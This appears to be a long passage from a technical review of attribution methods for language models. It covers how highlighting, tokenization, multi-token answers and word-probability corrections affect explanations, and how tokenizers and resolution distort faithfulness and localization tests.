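### How people use highlighted words and sentences

Zafar and colleagues tested whether people work better with highlighted words or sentences. They recruited people on Toloka, a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned them to see no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Each person labelled 50 texts. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive, and the other whether a Wikipedia article had a promotional tone.

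The highlights marked the 10 per cent of each text with the highest SHAP scores for a BERT classifier. The researchers scored each word by averaging the scores of its tokens. They cut off highlighted sentences at the 10 per cent limit, which is about 23 words in an average film review.

| Task | Highlights | Correct labels | Seconds for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | none | 87% | 2,111 |
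| Film reviews | words | 80% | 2,084 |
| Film reviews | sentences | 84% | 2,104 |
| Wikipedia articles | none | 62% | 2,292 |
| Wikipedia articles | words | 61% | 3,134 |
| Wikipedia articles | sentences | 65% | 2,047 |

Sentences did better than words on both tasks, but the accuracy tests don't support Zafar and colleagues' claim that the improvement was significant. The p-values for sentences against words were 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for the articles, both above their threshold of 0.017, which was corrected for multiple comparisons. The tests also treat 2,150 and 1,950 answers as independent, although each participant gave 50 answers, so they came from about 43 and 39 people. A few unusually careful or careless participants could have produced much of the difference.

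The film review results are a reason for caution about highlights in general. People labelled the reviews best without highlights, even though the classifier was right 92 per cent of the time. When shown highlights, they may have relied too much on the marked passages and read the rest less carefully.

The study measured whether people labelled the texts correctly, not whether they understood the classifier. Someone who sees the sentence about the dirty room in Leeds can label the review correctly and still be wrong about why the model gave it the same label. Asking people to predict how the model's output changes when someone edits the text would be a better test of understanding.

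Token scores did better than sentence scores in a test on the model itself. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units until BERT's prediction changed. For film reviews, they had to remove an average of 15 per cent of the text with token scores and 61 per cent with sentence scores. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because removing a sentence also removes words that the prediction didn't depend on. When they ranked sentences by the sum of their token scores, the sentence figure rose from 61 to 68 per cent. Scoring sentences directly was better in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, so an analyst who wants to rank sentences should probably do that.

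### When the best unit depends on the method

The better unit can also depend on how the scores are computed. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace a statement by an AI agent back through a long conversation to the user message or tool result it came from. At each step, their system scores segments of the earlier conversation, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring segment, and follows the highest-scoring turns further back. They compared words and sentences as segments on 122 statements from 20 conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B and two benchmarks, ConFETTI and TauBench. The differences below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

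| How the segments get scores | Better unit | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Sentences | 0.16 (ConFETTI) and 0.13 (TauBench) for correct links between turns |
| AT2, a learned weighting of attention | Sentences on ConFETTI, mixed on TauBench | 0.11 (ConFETTI) for correct links |
| AttnTrace, attention over random samples of the text | Words | 0.07 for correct links and 0.28 for original sources found (TauBench) |

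Tang and colleagues explain the first result by attention's tendency to concentrate on punctuation and common words, which they say sentences "average out". But their formula for average attention adds up the attention to all the tokens in a sentence, so a spike on a comma still counts in full. Sentences probably help because the other words count too. When words are the segments, a whole turn gets the score of its most attended word, which may be that comma.

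AttnTrace, by contrast, repeatedly samples parts of the conversation, and smaller segments let it separate relevant content from its surroundings more precisely. They also make it much slower, so Tang and colleagues use sentences throughout their main experiments. Each benchmark has only ten conversations, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the reversal between methods is a good reason not to assume that one unit is always best.

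In other cases the choice of unit hardly matters. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts in which a single example reveals the correct rule. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean doubling the letters or adding two, but "vvv → vvvvv" can only mean adding two. The researchers checked whether attribution methods ranked that example in the top two.

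They usually added up the token scores within each example. In a second version, they averaged the embeddings of an example's tokens and scored the result as one unit. Accuracy barely changed, except for gradient times input on one task. Using the highest token score in each example gave similar results overall.

This is reassuring for anyone ranking examples in a prompt, but it probably doesn't extend to words. The examples in these prompts are similar in length, so sums and averages tend to rank them the same way, and the test uses only the ranking. Words can vary much more in length, from one token to five or more.

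Ye and colleagues also removed whole examples, which was generally the most accurate method, but for Gemma-2-2B it ranked the key example first only 50 to 56 per cent of the time on four of the five tasks of this kind. The model often had a default rule. In one task, it could either copy the letter at a fixed position or pick the odd one out. Without the key example, it was right 98 per cent of the time when the first rule was correct and 0.5 per cent when the second was. If the default is correct, removing the key example changes almost nothing, so the example's score is close to zero even when the unit is well chosen.

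### What to disclose about the units

Since the choice of unit can change both the scores and how people read them, anyone who publishes an explanation should report:

- How the model's tokenizer splits the words under discussion. Readers can then see where one token contains two morphemes or a name is in several pieces.
- Who or what chose the scored units, and whether this happened before anyone saw the scores. An analyst who tries words, phrases and sentences can otherwise keep the version that looks most convincing.
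- Whether the method scored each unit as a whole or combined smaller scores, and by which rule. Zafar and colleagues got better sentence rankings from direct scores than from sums.
- What replaced the removed text, and which parts of the input had no score. A score for "Dave" means one thing if the replacement is "Sarah" and another if it is a random name, and readers may take unscored words to be unimportant.
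- Whether a heatmap spreads one score over several pieces. Without this information, readers of Altinok's grammar maps could think that each suffix had been scored separately.
- How the main finding changes with at least one finer or coarser unit. If a sentence has a high score, the scores of its words may show whether the model responded to "dirty" or to "Leeds".

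## Explaining an answer that takes several tokens

The tokenizer also determines which predictions an attribution method can explain. A language model predicts one token at a time, so if it writes the Italian word "professoressa" (a female professor) as two tokens, it makes two predictions. Anyone who asks why the model produced that word has to decide which prediction, or combination of predictions, the attribution scores should explain.

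### The first piece, an average or the whole word

The simplest choice is to explain only the first token. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) did this in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, which used brain scans of 147 people listening to stories. They gave the same stories to three language models, scored how much each of the ten preceding words contributed to predicting the next word, and used the scores to predict brain activity. They added up the scores of each input word's tokens, but explained only the first token of the next word, or the second if the first was empty.

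Explaining only the first token works well if that token nearly identifies the word, as "Himal" does. But if a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", the scores explain why the model predicted "un", which could equally have led to "unlikely". *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several correct answers, also uses only the first token of each answer, a convention that cannot distinguish "San Diego" from "San Francisco".

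An analyst can instead compute scores for every piece and combine them. For a word with pieces $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ after a context $c$,

$$\log p(s_1, \ldots, s_k \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the scores for a sum of outputs are the sums of the scores for each output. If the analyst explains log probabilities and keeps the earlier answer tokens fixed, adding up the scores for each answer token explains the log probability of the whole answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this sum as its target when an answer has several tokens. Taking the mean divides the sum by the number of answer tokens, so the ranking of input tokens stays the same. Taking the maximum doesn't explain any single quantity, because one input token's score may come from the prediction of the first answer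 token and another's from the prediction of the last.

### When one word is the beginning of another

The probability of a token sequence can include the probability of more than one word. Suppose a tokenizer splits the Italian word "professoressa" into "professore", which is also the masculine form, and "ssa". The model writes the token "professore" first for either word, so that token's probability covers both.

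Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, give a correction for tokenizers that mark where words begin, as those of the GPT models do:

$$p(w \mid c) = p(s_1, \ldots, s_k \mid c) \cdot \frac{P(\text{boundary} \mid c, w)}{P(\text{boundary} \mid c)}$$

A boundary means the next token starts a new word or ends the text. The numerator is the probability that the word ends after its last token. The denominator is the probability that the previous word had ended, which should be counted in that word's probability. If a tokenizer marks the ends of words rather than the beginnings, the product generally needs no correction.

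The numbers below are invented, and they assume that the previous word has certainly ended.

| Word | Product of the pieces | Probability of a boundary | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| professore | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| professoressa | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 1 | 0.855 |

Without the correction, the masculine form looks slightly more likely, although the model would write the feminine form 19 times as often. Attribution scores for the uncorrected 0.90 would mostly show why the model wrote about a professor. The evidence about gender affects whether "ssa" or a boundary comes next, a step the uncorrected target omits.

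Another tokenizer might split the words into "professor" + "e" and "professor" + "essa". Neither token sequence is then the beginning of the other, so the correction matters much less. But both words start with the same token, so explaining that token can't show why the model chose one gender.

In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024), Oh and Schuler independently found the same problem and proved that uncorrected word probabilities can add up to more than 1. If a model assigns a probability of 1 to "mat" as the next token and to "ron" as the token after it, the words "mat" and "matron" both get a probability of 1.

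The correction often makes little difference. Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses of reading times and word lengths with it, and the conclusions stayed the same. On two collections of reading times, corrected probabilities fitted the data slightly better in their analysis but worse in Oh and Schuler's, perhaps because the two teams used different statistical models. The correction is worth using whether or not it improves the fit, because it gives the probability of the right word.

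### Choosing between words of different lengths

A contrastive explanation shows why a model produced one output instead of another. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, developed such explanations for models that translate speech into text. When someone says "I am curious" in English, an Italian translation has to use "curioso" for a man or "curiosa" for a woman. Conti and colleagues hid random parts of the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and recorded how the probabilities of the two words changed. They used Pimentel and Meister's correction to compare words with different numbers of tokens.

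The usual contrastive score subtracts the change in the alternative's probability from the change in the chosen word's. Conti and colleagues used a relative score instead. Let $a$ be the probability of the chosen word with the full audio and $b$ that of the alternative, and let $a'$ and $b'$ be their probabilities with part of the audio hidden. The two scores are then

$$S_{\text{diff}} = (a - a') - (b - b') \qquad S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{a'}{a'+b'}$$

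Suppose that "curiosa" starts at 0.90 and "curioso" at 0.001, and that one part of the audio contains the word "curious" while another carries the pitch of the voice.

| Hidden part | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "curious" | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0 |
| The pitch | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Hiding the word halves both probabilities and gives no information about gender, but the word still gets the higher difference score. The relative score identifies only the pitch. The correction is also simpler with the relative score, because both words follow the same context and the denominator therefore cancels.

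The experiments support the relative score. For translations into French, maps made with the difference score were almost the same as non-contrastive maps (a correlation of 0.93, against 0.33 for the relative score). Conti and colleagues then hid the highest-scoring audio and ran the model again. With the difference score, fewer than 20 per cent of the translations contained either form of the word after they hid 2 per cent of the audio. With the relative score, more than 30 per cent still did after they hid 20 per cent.

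Hiding the top 5 per cent of the audio switched over 70 per cent of feminine words to the masculine, while switches from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30 per cent. Both rates count only translations in which the word still appeared in one form or the other. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default, in which case there would be no masculine cue to hide. A follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), reports that hiding 1 to 20 per cent of the audio flipped the gender in 37 to 47 per cent of examples, and it bases its analysis on those examples.

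Conti and colleagues also tested whether the word-boundary correction improved the explanations, and found no significant difference in flip rate compared with multiplying the pieces' probabilities. The two methods ranked the masculine and feminine forms differently in fewer than ten examples, but the correction had a large effect in those. In one, the model translated "student" as "studentessa", split into "studente" and "ssa". The product gave the masculine "studente" a probability of 0.908 and the feminine 0.899, while the correction lowered the masculine to 0.004. Taking the $n$-th root of a product of $n$ probabilities, another common remedy for unequal lengths, would give the feminine √0.899 ≈ 0.95. That puts the two words in the right order but makes them look about equally likely.

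Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, compare single tokens instead of whole words. They find the first token at which a wrong answer departs from a correct one and explain why the model ranked it above one alternative token. Substituting the alternative must lead the model to a correct answer. On four benchmarks, only 17 to 41 per cent of failures had a suitable pair of tokens, and the attribution scores were informative for some of these but not all. The method also fits "studente" and "studentessa" poorly, because the alternatives to "ssa" include every token that can follow a finished word, such as a comma or the start of another word.

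### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

- the score, such as a logit (the model's raw output for a token) or a log probability
- what stays fixed
- the output to be explained
- the process by which the model generates text, such as one token after another
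- the features that can receive attribution.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The same method can answer three different questions about it.

| Question | Output explained | Kept fixed | Can receive a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir" at that point? | "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words explain "noir", given the text so far? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
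| Which prompt words explain the translation? | the whole sentence | the whole sentence | the prompt |

Text that stays fixed is still part of the model's input, but it gets no score. Most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est" for the question in the top row and to "black" for the one in the middle row.

The 120-question test used the top row's settings. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the attribution, the question 25 per cent, the system prompt 10 per cent, and tokens that only format the conversation the remaining 36 per cent. Nguyen then kept the earlier output fixed and ran the test again. The two rankings of prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63, and nearly half of the top five changed. Fixing the output therefore did more than remove the earlier tokens' 29 per cent, which would have left the prompt tokens in the same order.

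Changing the score had a similar effect. Rankings based on the logit, the probability and the log probability of the same token had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The probability and log probability can produce different rankings because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path. At any one input, the probability's gradient is the log probability's gradient multiplied by the probability, so both rank the features identically. But the probability changes along the path, so the two scores weight parts of the path differently.

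What stays fixed can also affect completeness. Nguyen's main model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can switch abruptly along the path of Integrated Gradients, and gradients don't capture the resulting jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47 per cent. Fixing the choice of subnetworks reduced it to 17 per cent. The rankings were still useful, since they beat random rankings for 91 per cent of the explained tokens in a deletion test. Adding token scores to get word scores is harder to justify for such a model, because it relies on the totals being right.

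Nguyen also argues that a test of an explanation should keep the original answer and measure how its score changes, because a newly generated answer is a different output. Conti and colleagues instead generated new translations. Their test is a good way to find out whether hiding audio would change what the user reads, but it doesn't directly check the probabilities that their attribution scores explain.

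These results all come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages may not hold for longer texts. The contract also doesn't specify which question to ask.

### Why later pieces point back to earlier ones

Nguyen's self-attribution fallacy is the mistake of concluding from high scores on the model's own output that the prompt hardly mattered. It is especially easy to make with the later pieces of a word. Suppose a model answers a question about mountains with "Himal" and "ayas". Once it has written "Himal", "ayas" is almost certain to follow, whatever the question was. An attribution map for "ayas" will correctly give "Himal" nearly all the credit, but the question may have determined the answer one step earlier. In the byte-level translation model ByT5, the source sentence's share of the attribution similarly fell after the start of each word.

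Some invented probabilities show how little the later piece can reveal about the question:

| Piece | With the question | With the question masked | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himal" | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6.40 |
| "ayas", after "Himal" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Explaining the log probability of the whole word, with its earlier pieces kept fixed, gives the question 6.41, almost all of it from the first piece. But if the analyst rescales each piece's map to add up to 1 before averaging, "ayas" counts as much as "Himal", so half of the explanation comes from a prediction that the question barely affected.

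### Answers with long reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning can likewise draw attribution away from the prompt. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions that required it to find several facts in a long text. When the model reasoned first, over 90 per cent of the attribution for its answer went to the reasoning. Only 9 per cent of the key input tokens ranked in the top 10 per cent of input tokens by attribution, compared with 26 per cent when the model answered directly. Their method, FlashTrace, takes the reasoning tokens, weighted by their attribution scores, as a new target and traces that target further back.

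In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) pass credit back through every earlier token. If an answer gets 0.8 of its score from a reasoning step and 0.2 directly from the prompt, and the step depends only on the prompt, the prompt gets all the credit. The method improved faithfulness by up to 40 per cent on average. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales each generated token's incoming scores to add up to 1. If an analyst applies it to single tokens, a three-piece word therefore counts three times as much as a one-piece word in the total. Walker and Ewetz worked with whole sentences, which avoids this problem for words.

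*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the log probability of the entire response, including the reasoning. The method replaces the chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text token, measures how much the log probability falls, and divides exactly that amount among the tokens. Near-certain pieces such as "ayas" add little to the total. In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace did best on the other three, whose questions cover several keys at once.

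If the reasoning has 500 tokens and the answer has two, a score for the entire response can be hard to interpret, because a prompt word that only affects how the model phrases its reasoning may outrank the word that decided the answer. The analyst can explain the two answer tokens alone and keep the reasoning fixed, but the scores will then leave out any effect the prompt had on the answer through the reasoning.

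## Comparing explanations across tokenizers and resolutions

Tests of how faithful an explanation is usually use tokens as their unit, and two language models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A hospital choosing between two models could therefore be misled if it prefers the one whose explanations score higher on such a test.

Suppose a 20-word hotel review calls the staff "nunca desagradable" ("never unpleasant"), and a Spanish model and a multilingual model each need both words to classify it as positive. The review is 20 tokens for the Spanish model. It is 30 for the multilingual model, whose tokenizer splits "desagradable" into "desa", "grada" and "ble" and several other words into pieces too. A sufficiency test that keeps the top 10 per cent of tokens keeps 2 for the Spanish model, enough for both words. It keeps 3 for the multilingual model, and the pieces of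 "desagradable" can take up all 3. If they do, only "unpleasant" is left, and the model's prediction changes. The multilingual model's explanation then gets a worse score, even if both explanations rank the same two words highest.

Tests of plausibility can have the same problem. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compares explanations of BERT with words that people or another language model marked as important. If a word is marked, all its tokens count as correct. Each method may select only as many tokens as the average number of marked *words*, which is three for film reviews. Suppose an annotator marks one word. If the word is a single token, an explanation that selects it and two others gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.5. If the word has three tokens and the explanation selects exactly those, the F1 score is 1. The methods in this test all explain BERT,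 so words are split the same way for each, but their scores aren't comparable with those for a model that has a different tokenizer.

### Multilingual and monolingual models

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether the same attribution methods are equally faithful in both kinds of model. They used encoders, which read a whole text at once, to classify text. They compared two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, with a monolingual BERT and a monolingual RoBERTa for each of English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Each language had three tasks, such as sentiment analysis or recognizing paraphrases. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.031 within each pair of models.

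The five attribution methods were attention, attention scaled by its gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. For most tasks, Zhao and Aletras measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency at 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens and averaged the results. They adjusted both measures for the model's output on a blank input, then divided by the result for randomly assigned scores. A value above 1 therefore means better than random, and higher is better for both measures. (In the original definition, lower sufficiency is better.)

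The table shows the multilingual model's score minus the monolingual model's, averaged over languages and methods.

| Comparison | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT and monolingual BERT | +0.072 | +0.100 |
| XLM-R and monolingual RoBERTa | −0.100 | −0.226 |
| XLM-R large and monolingual RoBERTa | −0.186 | −0.197 |

Explanations of mBERT scored higher than those of its monolingual counterparts, while explanations of XLM-R scored lower. Zhao and Aletras suggest two causes, model size and tokenization. The results for size are mixed, since the sufficiency gap grew with the larger XLM-R but the comprehensiveness gap shrank slightly. Both versions of XLM-R use the same tokenizer, so tokenization can't explain either change.

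They measured tokenization by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. On the English tasks, XLM-R's fertility is 1.32, compared with 1.13 for the monolingual RoBERTa. The more a multilingual model split words compared with its monolingual counterpart, the worse its explanations scored. Across English, Spanish and French, the fertility gap between the models had a correlation of −0.86 with the sufficiency gap and −0.91 with the comprehensiveness gap.

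These correlations are based on only six points. The published table also appears to swap the headings for the two model families, and its faithfulness gaps for XLM-R match those of the large version. The table below corrects the headings and adds Hindi.

| Language and multilingual model | Fertility gap | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, mBERT | 0.064 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
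| Spanish, mBERT | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| French, mBERT | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.202 |
| English, XLM-R large | 0.195 | −0.300 | −0.250 |
| Spanish, XLM-R large | 0.119 | −0.240 | −0.099 |
| French, XLM-R large | 0.186 | −0.236 | −0.434 |
| Hindi, mBERT | 0.358 | 0.039 | −0.080 |
| Hindi, XLM-R large | −2.148 | −0.035 | −0.018 |

Without Hindi, the points form two clusters, one for each model family. A variable that encodes only the family has correlations of −0.99 and −0.89 with the two faithfulness gaps. Fertility therefore predicts the gaps about as well as any other difference between the families would, including size and training data.

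Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out of this analysis because they saw no substantial difference in faithfulness there. But that is evidence against their hypothesis. The Hindi RoBERTa splits the average word into 3.67 tokens and XLM-R into only 1.52, so XLM-R's explanations should score much higher if splitting words reduces faithfulness. They score about the same. With Hindi included, the correlations fall to about −0.10 and −0.14, although one extreme point has a large influence on these figures. (They left out Chinese because it doesn't put spaces between words.)

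### Replacing the tokenizer

Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence, because it changes the tokenizer but keeps most of the model. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the tokenizer of the French RoBERTa and filled in the new embedding table with *FOCUS* (Dobler and de Melo, 2023). This method keeps the XLM-R embeddings for tokens that both vocabularies contain, and gives every other French token a weighted average of the embeddings of similar shared tokens. The layers above the embedding table start out unchanged, and the model is then trained on the French tasks as usual.

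They also tested an English RoBERTa that *WECHSEL* (Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz, 2021) had adapted to French with a similar method, matching French tokens to English tokens close in meaning.

| Model | Tokenizer | Comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients | Comprehensiveness, all five methods | Sufficiency, all five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.667 | 1.510 | 1.241 |
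| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.474 | 1.345 | 1.220 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.435 | 1.370 | 1.190 |
| XLM-R | multilingual | 1.069 | 1.055 | 1.049 |

Switching XLM-R to the French tokenizer raised its comprehensiveness under Integrated Gradients from 1.069 to 1.435, closing 61 per cent of the gap to the French RoBERTa. On average across the five methods, the switch closed 69 per cent of the comprehensiveness gap and 73 per cent of the sufficiency gap.

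Extra training could have produced such a rise, but the paper's appendix describes no training of the adapted XLM-R except on the tasks themselves. The WECHSEL model is a weaker test because its developers trained it further on French text after replacing the embeddings.

The tokenizer swap also replaced many of XLM-R's learned embeddings with averages, which is a more serious confound. Zhao and Aletras don't report the adapted models' accuracy, so readers can't tell whether this harmed XLM-R. A damaged model might rely on a few obvious words, which would make its explanations look more faithful. A useful control would give XLM-R another new tokenizer that splits French words as much as its old one. If the scores still rose, the replaced embeddings would be the likely cause.

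### Why the soft tests found no gap

Zhao and Aletras also used "soft" versions of the two measures, which don't use a fixed number of tokens. A soft test partly blanks each token at random, by an amount that depends on the token's attribution score. With these measures, the average gap between multilingual and monolingual models almost disappeared. Either the explanations were equally faithful and the ordinary tests showed a false gap, or the soft tests missed a real one.

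The detailed results for soft comprehensiveness suggest that the test is insensitive. All 60 English scores, covering four models, five methods and three tasks, lie between 1.17 and 1.22, while the corresponding ordinary comprehensiveness scores range from 0.92 to 3.21. Because the test gives attention and Integrated Gradients nearly the same score on film reviews, news articles and reading comprehension, we can learn little about two models from its failure to separate them. Soft sufficiency varied more but showed no significant average gap either.

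Soft tests can also depend on the tokenizer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a version that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. A one-token word with a score of 0.8 is then kept 80 per cent of the time, but a three-token word whose tokens each score 0.8 is kept whole only 51 per cent of the time.

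Huang and Chan identify a different fault in these tests. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.2, the test keeps three times as many tokens for the first method, which can raise its sufficiency even if both methods rank the tokens identically. They correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

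Scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, average 0.6. For a target of 0.45, $\alpha$ is 2 and the scores become 0.81 and 0.09. The correction makes methods comparable on one model, but it still counts tokens, so keeping the same share of tokens can leave different numbers of words intact under two tokenizers.

The gap in the ordinary tests also depends on how many tokens the test keeps. The average sufficiency gap between mBERT and monolingual BERT was 0.106 when the test kept 10 per cent of the tokens and 0.030 when it kept 50 per cent. Such an effect is plausible, since half of a text has room for most of the important words however the tokenizer splits them. But splitting can't be the only cause, because mBERT splits more words and still did better at 10 per cent. Going by the hotel review example, it should have done worse.

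### Perfect explanations with different scores

Even without any difference in tokenization, faithfulness scores can mislead when they compare models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, examined the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in output as a test removes an input's $N$ features one by one in the order $r$:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x \text{ without } r_1,\ldots,r_i\big)\Big]$$

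Removing the highest-scoring features first measures comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring first measures sufficiency, for which lower values are better.

Edin and colleagues compare two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both models output 1 when all features are present, and each model's weights are a perfect explanation of it. Removing the features one by one, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Its comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, 0.75, while the second model's is 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer features.

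The difference remains after dividing by a random baseline, as Zhao and Aletras did. Removing the features in random order averages 0.625 for both models, so the two perfect explanations score 1.20 and 1.44. That gap is larger than the average gaps between multilingual and monolingual models.

The same calculation shows the effect a tokenizer can have. Suppose only one word in a four-word text affects the output, which is 1 with the word and 0 without it. The explanation is perfect in every row.

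| How the model reads the important word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Three pieces, all of them necessary | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three pieces, each worth a third | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Three pieces, any one of them enough | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the best and worst results that any order of removal could achieve for that model and input:

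$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lower}}{\mathrm{upper} - \mathrm{lower}}$$

This gives every row in the table a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, as it should. Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, so they use beam search for longer texts. Beam search extends only the most promising orders at each step. For BERT and a text of a hundred tokens, this took about a minute on one graphics processor.

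They tested twelve language models with up to eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or poor, depending on the model. The next table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalization agree, where 1 means the same order.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
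|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies that compared unnormalized scores across models, and concluded that those studies' findings may be misleading.

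Normalization doesn't fully remove the tokenizer's effect, which Edin and colleagues didn't test. Suppose the important word in the four-word text is a single token, and the explanation wrongly ranks an irrelevant word above it. If the irrelevant word is one token, normalized comprehensiveness is 0.67. If it is three tokens, the test takes three steps to remove it and the score falls to 0.40, even though the explanation makes the same mistake.

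The published scores therefore can't show whether XLM-R's explanations became more faithful with the French tokenizer or only did better on the test, since either would raise them. A more direct experiment would score whole words, remove the same number of words from each model's input, and normalize the results. If the gap between the original XLM-R and the French RoBERTa disappeared, the token-based test would probably have caused most of it.

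### Tests on decoder models

The tokenizer replacement experiment used encoders, but today's chatbots are decoders, which write text one token at a time. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that replaces a current decoder's tokenizer and compares the faithfulness of its explanations before and after.

The closest evidence comes from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which tested seven decoders with up to 8 billion parameters. It kept the top 20 per cent of tokens and compared the result with 50 random sets of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50 per cent is chance.

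Basu and Chakraborty found that tokenization did not predict faithfulness across languages. GPT-2's tokenizer expands Hindi text by a factor of 8.1 and French text by 1.8, but attention had a win rate of 65.4 per cent in Hindi and only 15.8 per cent in French. The texts also differed between languages, and using English reviews translated into French instead of original French ones raised GPT-2's win rate to 37.6 per cent with the same tokenizer.

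The random sets depend on the tokenizer too. A random 20 per cent of tokens includes a given one-token word 20 per cent of the time, but includes all of a three-token word less than 1 per cent of the time. An explanation that tends to give neighbouring tokens similar scores keeps more words intact, so it may beat random sets more easily in a language whose words are often split into several tokens. This could have raised the Hindi result. Training decoders that differ only in their tokenizers, and testing them word by word on the same texts, would avoid both problems.

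### Coarse maps in localization tests

Image models raise a similar problem when explanations differ in resolution. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 attribution methods on a convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 photographs. One test is the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. Another measures the share of the attribution map's total score that lies inside the object's exact outline. VarGrad, which appears in the table with Grad-CAM, measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies between noisy copies of the image.

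| Model | Pointing game: Grad-CAM | Pointing game: VarGrad | Share inside outline: Grad-CAM | Share inside outline: VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
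| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM gets a perfect pointing score on Swin-B and MaxViT-S, where its map is a 7 by 7 grid enlarged 32 times. The object boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average and are usually near the centre, so the peak of a broad blob in roughly the right place falls inside the box. A pixel-level map can have most of its score on the object and still fail because its peak is one noisy pixel in the background.

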